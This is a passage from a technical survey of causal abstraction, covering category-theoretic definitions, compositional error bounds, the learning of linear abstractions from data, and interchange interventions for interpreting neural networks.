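The equation needs processes that compose, but it doesn't need copying, so Lorenz and Tull also apply it to quantum circuits, whose states cannot be copied. The detailed model is a circuit, the coarse model is an ordinary causal model, and a measurement can serve as τ. In one example, a circuit predicts where a photograph was taken, and the coarse model predicts the weather and the type of road, then the country, and finally the location. Matching only the inputs and outputs would not show that any part of the circuit represents the road. A stricter test replaces the gates that produce the relevant quantum state with an arbitrary state. Measuring the road type and running the rest of the coarse model must then give the same result as running the rest of the circuit. If the circuit passes, its summarised output can depend on the quantum state only through the result of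 the measurement. Lorenz and Tull acknowledge that such constraints might remove the quantum effects that make a circuit useful. They give definitions and examples but do not explain a trained circuit, and a fully causal version would need a theory of quantum causal models that does not yet fit their framework.

### Why an earlier natural transformation was too restrictive

Jun Otsuka and Hayato Saigo had already used natural transformations to compare causal models in 2022. Lorenz and Tull describe the earlier proposal as more restricted and best suited to equivalent models rather than genuine abstraction.

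The likely reason is that a natural transformation between two models of the same graph has one conversion map for each variable. Such a map can change units or group four doses into two, but it cannot add LDL to HDL, because that would require both variables as inputs. If all the conversion maps are reversible, the two models contain the same information in different forms, and the natural transformation expresses their equivalence. To reduce the number of variables, we need a way to match one coarse variable with several detailed ones.

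Lorenz and Tull use a map π that sends each coarse variable to a list of detailed variables. They require the equation to hold only for the queries. Requiring it to hold for each mechanism separately would exclude some constructive abstractions, as Englberger and Dhami's definition does.

### What the common definition explains

The main gain is an explanation of why ω, the map between interventions, caused trouble. Beckers and Halpern showed by example that ω should not be chosen freely, and then constructed it from τ. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), which develops a different theory of causal models, also notes that an exact transformation needs a separate map between interventions, while its own definition does not. In Lorenz and Tull's account, the separate map is needed because each intervention comes with a particular value. If the values are left open,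 the wires of a constructive abstraction allow only one match for each coarse query, and substituting values then produces ω.

We can test this explanation on the two models in which X₂ either copies X₁ or is unrelated to it. In a constructive abstraction that maps every state to itself, do(X₁) in one model can correspond only to do(X₁) in the other. Setting X₁ changes X₂ in only one of the models, so the equation fails, as it should. But the pair still satisfies Lorenz and Tull's definition of an exact transformation, because an upward abstraction leaves the choice of ω open. They identify this loophole but don't close it in every case. They recommend downward abstraction as the default, and suggest that upward definitions became prominent partly because few researchers knew about models with open inputs.

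The framework also clarifies disagreements about definitions. Someone who only sets an object's mass, velocity and height together can use its energies as a faithful summary, while someone who changes the mass alone cannot. Both can accept the same equation and differ only in which queries they need. Adding queries makes an abstraction stricter, and a claim that one model abstracts another is incomplete unless it specifies the queries.

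For ordinary causal models, most of this is a restatement, with some generalisation to interventions other than do. The arithmetic in the dose example is the same with or without functors, and the framework does not supply the groups of doses or responses. It also leaves Beckers and Halpern's conjecture open. Lorenz and Tull find that, in their own version of strong abstraction, allowing only do-interventions in the detailed model amounts to dividing its variables into separate groups. This result supports the idea behind the conjecture but does not prove it, because their definitions differ too much from the original ones.

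The equation also has to hold exactly. If the low doses produced responses with probabilities 0.20 and 0.21, the grouping would fail just as it does with 0.20 and 0.40, so work with real data needs an approximate version.

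## Abstraction one mechanism at a time

In a constructive abstraction, the coarse model must agree with the detailed model on queries about every intervention on the coarse variables, but its mechanisms need not correspond to particular parts of the detailed model. A stricter definition would match the models mechanism by mechanism. This is natural in category theory, because a functor translates a diagram box by box.

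### Translating the graph

Englberger and Dhami published such a definition in October 2025. It combines a functor ι with a natural transformation τ. The functor translates the coarse graph's diagrams into the detailed graph's. It sends each coarse variable to a group of detailed variables, and each coarse mechanism to a diagram that produces this group from the groups of its parents. The natural transformation has one deterministic map for each coarse variable, which turns the detailed values in the group into a coarse value. For every coarse variable A with parents pa(A), the maps must satisfy

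τ_A ∘ P_A = Q_A ∘ τ_pa(A),

where Q_A is the coarse mechanism and P_A is the channel that the detailed model assigns to its translation. If the equation holds for each mechanism, it holds for every diagram built from them.

In Otsuka and Saigo's more restrictive proposal, the functor goes the other way, from the detailed graph to the coarse one. Englberger and Dhami point out that merging a chain A → B → C into a single variable would then require a deterministic map from the value of A alone to values for all three, but A usually doesn't determine B and C.

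The functor ι must also embed the coarse graph's intervention diagrams in the detailed graph's. According to Englberger and Dhami, the coarse graphs that allow this are exactly the acyclic ones that result from repeating two operations:

- Merge two variables. The merged variable keeps all the arrows into and out of both.
- Delete a variable that has arrows to at most one other variable, and draw arrows from its parents to its child.

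In the rain example, we can delete the sensor by composing its mechanism with the alarm's, which leaves rain → alarm. We can't delete the patient's health U from the supplement example, because U affects both the supplement A and recovery B. The translations of A's and B's mechanisms would each contain a box for U, and as we saw with Yin and Zhang's rules, repeating that box changes the predictions.

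### What needed repair

Englberger and Dhami identify intervention diagrams as those in which every box appears at most once, and state that only one such diagram leads from any set of variables to any other. Lorenz and Tull show that this is false even for a graph with a single arrow, such as rain → sensor. One diagram takes a value for rain as input and feeds it to the sensor's box. Another discards the input, draws a new value from rain's own box and feeds that to the sensor's box. Neither diagram repeats a box, but only the first represents an intervention on rain, because the second ignores its input.

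The fix is to allow only diagrams in which every box leads to an output and no mechanism runs for a variable whose value comes from outside. These diagrams don't form a category, because joining two of them can repeat a box, as the supplement example shows. But they are exactly the do-queries that define constructive abstraction.

Englberger and Dhami's main theorem equates the original definition with a form of constructive abstraction. Lorenz and Tull show that the repaired definition is stricter, because some constructive abstractions don't satisfy it. They call the repaired version mechanism-level abstraction. It is the causal case of component-level abstraction, which applies to any model built from boxes.

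A component-level abstraction translates each coarse box into a diagram of detailed boxes. Translating a coarse query box by box must give the same diagram as the corresponding detailed query, not just a diagram with the same numbers. In the simplest case, the translation leaves the values unchanged and expands each coarse box into its parts. Examples include implementing a mechanism as a neural network and replacing a random mechanism with a deterministic function and a source of noise.

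### Matching answers, different parts

One of Lorenz and Tull's examples has a variable W that determines Z, which determines X and Y. The coarse model leaves out Z and has arrows directly from W to X and Y.

Suppose W is a switch, Z is a relay, X is a lamp and Y is a fan. The relay closes whenever the switch is on, and the lamp and fan run whenever the relay is closed. In the coarse model, the switch controls the lamp and fan directly. This model is right about every query that concerns only the switch, lamp and fan. For example, if someone disconnects the lamp, the fan still follows the switch in both models. The coarse model is therefore a constructive abstraction.

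The parts don't match, though. The coarse lamp mechanism translates into a relay followed by a lamp, and the coarse fan mechanism translates into a relay followed by a fan. Combining these translations gives a diagram with two relays, but the detailed model has only one.

With a perfect relay, the difference doesn't affect the predictions, because two perfect relays with the same input always agree. But suppose the relay fails to close 10% of the time. With the switch on, a single shared relay turns on both the lamp and the fan with probability 0.9, while two independent relays do so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The coarse graph makes the lamp and the fan independent once we know the switch's state, so no choice of mechanisms on that graph can reproduce the shared relay. In this case, the coarse model also fails as a constructive abstraction.

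The rules for redrawing determine whether the original pair of models matches at the level of mechanisms. The ordinary rules of Markov categories don't treat any of the model's boxes as deterministic, so the diagrams with one and two relays are different. If we add the rule that every box is deterministic, we can slide the copying step below the relay, and the two diagrams become equal. Lorenz and Tull consider the ordinary rules more natural for a typical causal model, and the added rule natural for deterministic models such as neural networks.

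The ordinary rules give a stronger guarantee. If the values stay as they are and the diagrams match under these rules, the coarse graph will still be right when we replace any detailed mechanism with another, noisy or not, and rebuild the coarse mechanisms from their parts. In the relay example, however, the coarse graph is right only as long as the relay never fails.

### A test on the graph

Lorenz and Tull's main theorem replaces the comparison of diagrams with a test on the detailed graph. For a coarse variable X, we collect the detailed variables in its group, together with all those that have a directed path to the group that avoids the groups of X's parents. We can call these the contributors to X. They are the variables whose boxes appear in the translation of X's mechanism. A constructive abstraction extends to the mechanisms exactly when its groups meet the condition for the chosen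 rules:

| Rules for redrawing | Condition |
|---|---|
| Every box is deterministic | No contributor to X belongs to another coarse variable's group |
| Ordinary Markov category | No detailed variable contributes to two coarse variables |
| Discarding an output need not equal discarding the inputs | As in the row above, and every variable in the group of a parent of X has a path to X's group, unless the parent is an input of the model |

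The relay contributes to both the lamp and the fan, so the example fails the condition for an ordinary Markov category. It passes the deterministic condition because the relay belongs to no group.

Some constructive abstractions fail all three conditions. Suppose a clock's display changes colour with the light in the room. One coarse variable groups the time and the colour but records only the time. The coarse model can correctly treat this variable as independent of the light. But the mechanism for the whole group takes the light as an input, and the coarse mechanism has no corresponding input. Lorenz and Tull give an abstract example of the same kind. Leaving the colour out of the group solves the problem here, so a failed test may reflect a careless grouping rather than a defect in the coarse model.

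The theorem can also reduce the number of equations to check. Checking a constructive abstraction directly means checking one equation for every set of coarse variables on which someone might intervene. The coarse voting model has six variables with mechanisms (two advertisements, three groups of voters and the result), so there are 2⁶ = 64 such sets. If the groups pass the test on the graph, the six equations for the individual mechanisms imply all the others. Lorenz and Tull find it surprising that a class of causal abstractions can be defined this way, without referring to interventions.

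Lorenz and Tull believe the notion is new, except that it appears implicitly in Englberger and Dhami's definition. The condition concerns only paths in a graph, so it could have been stated without category theory. But earlier definitions compared only the answers to queries, and the question arose once people asked whether a functor could also translate the mechanisms. The theorem also corrects Englberger and Dhami's claim of equivalence.

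### How often the mechanisms match

How much mechanism-level abstraction matters in practice depends on how many useful coarse models satisfy it. Lorenz and Tull ask whether most practical examples do, and whether we should expect it of any good constructive abstraction, but they answer neither question. They find that the main examples in Beckers and Halpern's paper, including the voters, match at the level of mechanisms. This is weak evidence about practice, because people who invent examples usually start from a familiar model and group its variables in an obvious way, which tends to produce a match.

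Densely connected neural networks are likely to be harder. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the coarse model first adds a and b, then adds c to the result, so the parents of the final sum are the first sum and c. In a dense network, the input a almost certainly also has a path to the output through neurons outside the group for the first sum. The input a is then a contributor to the final sum, so the network fails even the deterministic condition. It fails even if the signals along these extra paths always cancel out, because the test depends only on the wiring.

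### Grouping values by their causes

Englberger and Dhami also consider a natural transformation that runs in the opposite direction. They start from a chain A → B → C and ask when the chain structure still holds if we group the values of B into coarser ones. In general, it holds only if all the detailed values of B in a group have the same effect on C, or if A affects only which group B falls into and not which value B takes within the group.

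The ordinary definition uses the first condition. For the second, Englberger and Dhami replace each map τ_A from detailed to coarse values with a channel ε_A from coarse to detailed values. This channel takes a coarse value and draws one of the detailed values it stands for, with the probabilities that these have in the detailed model. The equation becomes

P_A ∘ ε_pa(A) = ε_A ∘ Q_A.

Englberger and Dhami call an abstraction effect-focused if filling in the details of A's parents and then running the detailed mechanism gives the same distribution as running the coarse mechanism and then filling in A's details. The coarse value of A is then a sufficient statistic for the coarse values of its parents.

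They illustrate this with 100 voters and a campaign that can run two advertisements. One way to simplify the model is to group voters who have the same probability of voting yes under every choice of advertisements. But some voters may favour the proposal more than others from the start and still respond to the advertisements in the same way. The reversed definition allows these voters to share a group, provided that once we know how many of them voted yes, knowing which advertisements ran doesn't help us work out which ones did.

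For example, suppose that an advertisement raises one voter's probability of voting yes from 0.2 to 0.6 and another's from 0.1 to 0.4, and that they vote independently:

| | No yes votes | One yes vote | Two yes votes | If one, probability that it is the first voter's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the advertisement | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| With the advertisement | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

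The last column is the same in both rows, so the number of yes votes captures the whole effect of the advertisement. The two probabilities rise by different amounts, but the advertisement multiplies both voters' odds of voting yes by six. In general, when voters decide independently, the number of yes votes captures the whole effect exactly when the advertisements change everyone's odds by the same factor.

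Here the ordinary definition would accept any division of the voters into groups, no matter how differently the voters respond to the advertisements, because every yes vote has the same effect on the result. The reversed definition is suited to studying the campaign's influence on voters, and the ordinary one to predicting whether the proposal passes.

The reversed definition has a drawback when someone intervenes on a coarse variable. In the altered dose example, if the model records only whether a patient responds, the coarse model that averages the two low doses satisfies the reversed definition but not the ordinary one. Under the reversed definition, do(low dose) means giving one of the two doses at random in the usual proportions, rather than choosing a particular dose.

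### Do-calculus on clustered graphs

Researchers sometimes simplify only the graph and keep the detailed values, for example when they know roughly how groups of variables affect one another but not how the variables within each group are connected. Tara Anand and colleagues proved in 2023 that Pearl's do-calculus is still valid on a graph whose nodes are groups of variables. If one of its rules applies to that graph, the rule's conclusion is true of the detailed model, even with hidden confounders.

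Englberger and Dhami extend this result to graphs from which variables have also been deleted. A confounder such as U in the supplement example can be deleted only if a two-headed arrow between A and B replaces it, marking a hidden common cause.

The proof uses Fritz and Klingler's cutting test to check the d-separation that each rule requires. The functor maps separate pieces of the coarse diagram to separate pieces of the detailed one, so the d-separation also holds in the detailed graph, where Pearl's original rule applies.

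The result holds in only one direction, since a clustered graph may not identify an effect that the detailed graph identifies. In the smoking example, suppose we merge smoking and tar. The merged variable affects cancer and shares a hidden cause with it, so the clustered graph doesn't identify the effect of setting smoking and tar together. The detailed graph does, because smoking affects cancer only through tar, and we can find tar's effect by adjusting for smoking.

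This result generalises a known theorem, and its short proof reuses an earlier categorical theorem. The result covers ordinary probabilistic models, and Englberger and Dhami leave the extension to other Markov categories for later work.

### Must a strong abstraction have separate groups?

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a constructive abstraction as a strong abstraction in which τ splits into separate functions, one for each coarse variable. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, meaning that τ splits this way whenever the coarse model allows every do-intervention and each has a detailed counterpart.

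A constructive abstraction's groups show where the detailed model represents each coarse variable. If the conjecture is true, agreement under interventions would show this too. Such agreement doesn't show it in general, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out for exact transformations.

Englberger and Dhami describe two abstractions that they consider strong but not constructive. In one, two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions in a plane that are not its axes. For instance, the detailed variables could be two numbers m and n, and the coarse variables A = m + n and B = m − n. Each coarse variable depends on both detailed ones, so the detailed variables can't be divided into separate groups, one for each coarse variable.

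But this example doesn't meet Beckers and Halpern's definition of a strong abstraction, because the coarse intervention do(A = 10) has no detailed counterpart. Holding A at 10 while leaving B free would require letting m and n vary while keeping their sum fixed. A do-intervention can only fix m, fix n or fix both. Fixing m alone leaves both A and B free to vary, and fixing both numbers determines B as well as A.

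The other example has three concepts in the same plane, as when a neural network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The values of any two determine the third, but a strong abstraction also requires that all three can be set independently.

The examples show how much the conjecture depends on the kind of intervention allowed. If we allow interventions that hold m + n fixed while m and n vary, the model with A and B matches the detailed one perfectly and still has no separate groups. This agrees with Lorenz and Tull's result for their version of strong abstraction. Their result doesn't settle the original conjecture, partly because they let the modeller choose the map between interventions, while Beckers and Halpern compute it from τ. The conjecture still has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

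## Approximate abstractions and how their errors add up

The definitions of abstraction so far require a coarse model to agree exactly with the detailed one, but few useful coarse models do. A theory of approximate abstraction has to measure how far the coarse model's predictions are from those of the detailed model. It also has to cover repeated simplification, since modellers often simplify a model that is already simplified.

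Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that errors should be compositional. If simplifying a model has error e₁ and simplifying the result has error e₂, the two steps together should have error at most e₁ + e₂. Without such a bound, researchers have to compare each new simplification with the original model, because a close match to the previous version doesn't guarantee a close match to the original. Rubenstein and colleagues had already proved the case in which both errors are zero.

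### Models, maps and distances

The setting is FinMod, a category from the master's thesis *The Category Theory of Causal Models* (Rischel, 2020). Its objects are causal models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. In the 2021 version, a map from a detailed model to a coarse one has three parts:

- An assignment of every detailed variable to a coarse variable, so that each coarse variable has a group of at least one.
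- A measurement function for each coarse variable, which computes its value from the values in its group.
- An intervention kernel for each coarse variable, which is a channel from a coarse value to values for the group.

For total cholesterol, the measurement function adds LDL and HDL. The intervention kernel describes how often each mixture of LDL and HDL results from the diets of people aiming for a given total.

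Such a map need not preserve any predictions, so it comes with an error. For a set S of coarse variables, let H_S be the coarse model's channel from the values imposed on S to all the coarse variables. Let L_S be the detailed model's channel when someone intervenes on the corresponding groups. If τ stands for the measurement functions and ι for the intervention kernels, the error is

max over S of d(H_S, τ ∘ L_S ∘ ι).

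The second channel chooses a detailed intervention, runs the detailed model and summarises the result. If d = 0 for every S, the two models agree exactly.

Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance as d. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between two distributions p and q, then draws a value from the chosen one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information, in bits, that this value gives on average about the coin flip. It is 0 if p and q are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The distance between p and q is the square root of the divergence, and the distance between two channels is the largest distance between their output distributions for any input. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.2 in one model and 0.3 in the other, the distance is about 0.098.

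### Why the errors add

In an ordinary category, two processes from X to Y are either equal or different. Enriching the category in metric spaces gives each set of processes a notion of distance, so that two processes can also be nearly equal. Composition must respect this distance. If f and g are processes from X to Y, then running the same process h after both, or the same process k before both, must not move them further apart:

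d(h ∘ f, h ∘ g) ≤ d(f, g) and d(f ∘ k, g ∘ k) ≤ d(f, g).

The guessing game shows why the Jensen–Shannon distance meets both conditions. The first inequality holds because processing a value cannot add information about the coin. For the second, suppose k generates the input at random. Telling the player which input k generated can only help, and even then the player does no better than with the input that reveals the most about the coin.

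Now take a detailed model L, a middle model M and a coarse model H. The first step has maps τ₁ and ι₁, and the second has τ₂ and ι₂. For any intervention on coarse variables, there are three predictions to compare:

- The coarse model gives H.
- The middle model gives τ₂ ∘ M ∘ ι₂.
- The detailed model gives τ₂ ∘ τ₁ ∘ L ∘ ι₁ ∘ ι₂.

By the triangle inequality, the distance from the coarse prediction to the detailed one is at most the distance from coarse to middle plus the distance from middle to detailed. The distance from coarse to middle is at most the second step's error, by definition. The middle and detailed predictions both start with ι₂ and end with τ₂, and removing these shared parts cannot reduce the distance between them. The distance from middle to detailed is therefore at most the distance between M and τ₁ ∘ L ∘ ι₁, which is at most the first step's error. So the distance from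 coarse to detailed is at most the sum of the two errors.

The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and the two conditions on composition. All three requirements can be stated without category theory, although category theory helped by making composition the first thing to check. The first condition on composition is a standard fact of information theory. Still, the theorem resolves a question any modeller might ask and extends a known result about exact transformations to inexact ones.

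Rischel and Weichwald also sketch how the bound could apply to reality, using a two-player game. One player picks an intervention and flips a coin to decide whether to carry it out or to sample from the model. The other player sees the result and guesses where it came from. The more accurate the best possible guesses are, the worse the model is. If a model is within distance a of reality by this measure, then a simplification of it with error b is within a + b of reality, and no new experiments are needed to show this. This assumes that people carry out and measure the coarse interventions in the way the map describes.

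### A small case

In the altered dose example, the two low doses produce a response with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The best single value for "low dose" is 0.3, which is wrong by 0.1 for each dose. (For yes-or-no outcomes, the plain difference in probability also satisfies the conditions of the theorem.)

Suppose a second step merges the low dose with another drug, for which the probability of a response is 0.4. The middle model gives 0.3 for the low dose, so the best value for the merged treatment is 0.35, with an error of 0.05. By the theorem, the final model is wrong by at most 0.15, and for dose 0 it is wrong by exactly that much. Merging everything in one step from the detailed model, where the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, would give 0.3, with an error of only 0.1. Choosing the best value at each step therefore keeps the total error within the bound but doesn't always minimize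 it.

These numbers treat each dose as a separate intervention. If the intervention kernel instead gives each low dose half of the time, 0.3 is exactly right and the first step has no error. Rischel and Weichwald expect a large error when one coarse intervention covers detailed ones with very different effects, but their definition doesn't guarantee one, because the kernel averages those effects. A doctor who always prescribes dose 0 needs the stricter comparison, which takes each detailed dose as an input and measures the distance between τ_Y ∘ P and Q ∘ τ_X. The same proof shows that these errors add too.

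When an abstraction merges interventions with different effects, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) treats the lost information as part of the coarse model's noise, which is similar to averaging.

### Measures that fail

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is probably the most common way to compare distributions in machine learning. It equals Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), where p is the reference distribution. It does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

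Rischel and Weichwald show the consequences with two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature. Each has settings from 1 to 100, and the temperature also runs from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes the second air conditioner's influence, and the next removes the first one's. They compare the predictions when someone sets both machines to 100:

| | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
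|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Second step | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the steps | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Both steps together | 1.52 | 0.37 |

The detailed model gives a 39% probability of a temperature above 1. By the paper's formulas, this falls to about 17% after the first step and about 1% after the second. (The paper prints 0.01% for the last figure.) KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability in the reference model. The second step greatly reduces the probability of high temperatures, but they get little weight because their probability in the middle model is already fairly low. They get much more weight when the detailed model is the reference. In general, two steps can have divergences as small as we like and a combined divergence as large as we like.

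Errors measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence without the square root also can't simply be added, though the problem is less severe. Two steps with errors of 0.01 each could give a total error of 0.04, because the square roots of the errors add.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another, so it depends on a chosen distance between outcomes. If two outcomes are 1 apart and the next map sends them to outcomes that are 2 apart, the error doubles even though that map adds no error of its own. The distance is compositional only if maps never stretch the distances between outcomes. Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern proposed an error measure of this kind in 2019. Rischel and Weichwald object that it requires a modeller to decide how much differences between newly invented variables matter before knowing whether the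 variables are any good. Their own measure ignores how far apart outcomes are, so if a room is certain to be at 20 degrees, confident predictions of 21 and 90 degrees get the same error.

### Learning an abstraction from data

So far, someone has had to supply the abstraction. Many methods for learning one from data use the α-abstraction, which also comes from Rischel's thesis. It consists of a set of relevant detailed variables, a function that assigns each of them to a coarse variable, and, for each coarse variable, a function that maps the values of its assigned detailed variables to a coarse value. All these functions must be surjective, so that they cover every coarse variable and every coarse value. Unlike the maps in the 2021 paper, an α-abstraction can leave out detailed variables and has no intervention kernel.

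*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) points out that the definition allows any surjective mapping, even if the models disagree, and that a separate error measures how much their predictions differ, using whatever distance or divergence the modeller chooses. A learning method can therefore start with a bad abstraction and reduce its error.

Researchers minimize different errors. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 method by Fabio Massimo Zennaro and co-authors uses the worst Jensen–Shannon error over all interventions, while two other methods average the KL divergence. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors across environments as well as interventions. Averages are easier to estimate from samples, but they are less reliable when abstractions are applied in sequence.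 A first step that is badly wrong about one intervention in a hundred can have a small average error, but the next step might keep only that intervention, so the combined error could be large.

Some methods also come with guarantees about the result of training. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under regularity conditions, the bound on the coarse model's error shrinks in proportion to the quantity that training minimises.

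### The semantic embedding principle

Earlier methods for learning causal abstractions each needed at least one of the following: complete causal models, their graphs, experimental data, or matched samples from both levels. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs none of these. It requires observations at each level, which can come from separate samples, and at least partial knowledge of which detailed variables belong to which coarse one. In neuroscience, for example, the location of a small brain region shows which lobe it belongs to.

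Their semantic embedding principle requires a map β from coarse values to detailed ones such that applying β and then the abstraction α returns the original coarse values (α ∘ β = identity). Applying α first and then β can lose information.

D'Acunto and colleagues apply the principle to linear summaries of Gaussian variables. Let V be a table of weights with one row per detailed variable and one column per coarse variable. They require VᵀV = I, which means the squared weights in each column sum to 1 and different columns are perpendicular. These tables form a curved space called the Stiefel manifold. For example, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, the coarse variable is y = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Embedding y gives (0.6y, 0.8y), and summarising this gives 0.36y + 0.64y = y.

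This condition is stricter than the principle. A plain average of two numbers satisfies the principle, because we can set both numbers to a given average and recover it by averaging them again, but it fails the condition because its squared weights add up to only 0.5. Every linear summary that reaches all coarse values has some β that satisfies the principle, so in this setting the principle alone excludes nothing of interest. D'Acunto and colleagues describe the stricter condition as convenient, partly because it preserves the geometry of the coarse space.

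If Σ_L and Σ_H are the covariance matrices of the detailed and coarse data, the problem is to minimise

trace((VᵀΣ_L V)⁻¹ Σ_H) + log det(VᵀΣ_L V), subject to VᵀV = I.

Up to a constant and a scale factor, this is the KL divergence between the coarse data and the summarised detailed data, and it is smallest when VᵀΣ_L V = Σ_H. Two of the three algorithms add a penalty for weights that contradict the known groups. The third, CLinSEPAL, requires each detailed variable to belong to exactly one group and learns the missing assignments along with the weights.

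D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score doesn't guarantee the right abstraction. If the detailed variables are independent and all have variance 1, every column of weights whose squares add up to 1 produces a coarse variable with variance 1. We then can't use the data to distinguish (x₁ + x₂)/√2 from (x₁ − x₂)/√2, although raising x₂ raises the first and lowers the second.

### What the experiments tested

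In the first synthetic tests, D'Acunto and colleagues gave the algorithms the correct groups and asked them to reduce 12 variables to 2, 4 or 6. They used 30 true abstractions for each size and ran each of the three algorithms from 50 starting points. All three aligned the distributions well and always put each detailed variable in a single group. With only 2 coarse variables, however, the learned weights were far from the true ones, because many different weights fit the data. The closeness score ignores the signs of the weights, so it would not penalise an algorithm for learning a difference instead of a sum.

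The next tests reduced 4 variables to 2 and hid the correct group for 25%, 50% or 75% of the variables. Only CLinSEPAL consistently returned separate groups.

The brain tests used scans of one resting adult, covering 45 regions, as the detailed data. D'Acunto and colleagues generated the coarse data by applying a known abstraction. CLinSEPAL recovered the reduction to 14 larger regions when given the correct groups. For 8 functional networks with uncertain membership, it found the right groups when the uncertainty was low and made some mistakes when it was higher. The tests show that the algorithm can often recover a linear summary when one exists, but not that two independently built brain models are related by one or that a learned summary predicts the effects of interventions.

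The larger gap is in predicting the effects of interventions, because the method learns only from observations. Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas and a microprocessor, with both valid and deliberately broken summaries. They then built six controlled tests in which the broken summary either looked the same as the valid one under observation or failed only under particular interventions. No purely observational measure detected the failures consistently. Their own measure detected them in all six tests by intervening on the mapped variables and disturbing the variables the summary left out. D'Acunto and colleagues use knowledge of the groups to make up for the missing experiments, and they guarantee correct predictions about interventions only if the method finds the true abstraction.

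### Whether the algorithm needed category theory

D'Acunto and colleagues define a causal model as a functor from a category with two objects and one arrow between them. The functor sends one object to the noise, the other to the observed variables, and the arrow to the functions that compute the variables from the noise. An abstraction is then a natural transformation. This definition suits their problem because they don't know the causal graphs, which earlier work used as the syntax for its functors.

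The algorithms use none of this structure. They take two covariance matrices and a table of possible groups, and solve the problem with existing optimisation techniques. The round-trip condition led to the problem, but it only requires a map to have a right inverse, which can be stated without functors. Category theory motivated the method and gave a way to describe it, but someone could have derived the same algorithms from linear algebra.

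The method also doesn't apply the lesson of the 2021 paper, because its KL objective is not compositional. Pinsker's inequality provides a simple repair. If the KL divergence is K, the two distributions differ by at most √(K/2) in the probability of any event, and these bounds add across steps. One of the algorithms stops when the divergence falls below 0.0001, which allows a difference of about 0.007. After two such steps, the result would differ from the original by at most about 0.014, though this bound covers only predictions for observations.

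## Finding an algorithm inside a neural network

A trained neural network consists of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, which the network computes from the previous layer using fixed weights. Researchers who study brains have to learn an abstraction from limited data, but those who study neural networks can read every weight, set any activation to any value and rerun the rest of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to look for a coarse model in the form of a human-readable algorithm that describes how the network gets its answers.

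### Swapping part of one run into another

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One algorithm adds a and b and then c, and another adds b and c and then a. They agree on every input, so the network's answers can't show which of them describes it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a theory whose journal version appeared in 2025, compare networks with algorithms using interchange interventions, which copy part of the internal state from one run into another. To test for the algorithm that starts with a + b:

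1. Choose a group of neurons that might store a + b.
2. Run the network on a source input, such as (4, 5, 7), and record the group's activations.
3. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the group with the recorded activations.
4. Let the network finish, and read its answer.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The source gives 4 + 5 = 9 and the base gives c = 3, so the algorithm's answer is 12.

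The network's answer depends on what the group stores:

| Stored in the group | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

A single swap can be misleading because, with (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping a group that stores b + c would also produce 12. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the source and the base are always the same input, this is the network's ordinary accuracy.

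Interchange interventions only use activations that some input produces, so Geiger and colleagues define the abstraction map only on those activations. The map sends the activations of a group of neurons on an input to the value that the algorithm computes on the same input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values in the algorithm, the match fails.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. That gives 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source when swapping one comparison, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources when swapping both. They built a network by hand to follow the algorithm and confirmed by computer that the network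 passes in every case.

The test is strict enough that one of Geiger and colleagues' own examples fails it. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Two neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with 0 in place of any negative result, a third computes x₁ + x₂, and the output is half the total. According to the paper, this network abstracts to an algorithm that checks which number is larger and then outputs that number. But if the base is (3, 1), the source is (1, 4), and we copy the values of the first two neurons from the source to the base, the algorithm selects the second number of the base, 1, while the network outputs (0 + 3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. An algorithm that computes the gap between the numbers, adds it to their sum and halves the result also gives 3.5, and it matches the network after every such swap.

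### Concepts spread across neurons

A network doesn't have to store each quantity in its own neurons. In the adding network, let s = a + b, and suppose two neurons hold u = s + c and v = s − c, with the answer read from u. The base (1, 2, 3) gives u = 6 and v = 0, and the source (4, 5, 7) gives u = 16 and v = 2. Replacing only s in the base run with its source value should give 9 + 3 = 12, but copying u from the source gives 16, and copying v leaves the answer at 6.

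We can still swap s by changing coordinates. We compute s = (u + v)/2 and c = (u − v)/2 in both runs, combine s = 9 from the source with c = 3 from the base, and convert back to u = 12 and v = 6. The answer is now 12. The variable s is a direction across two neurons. An algorithm is a distributed abstraction of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after a reversible change of variables, φ, in each layer.

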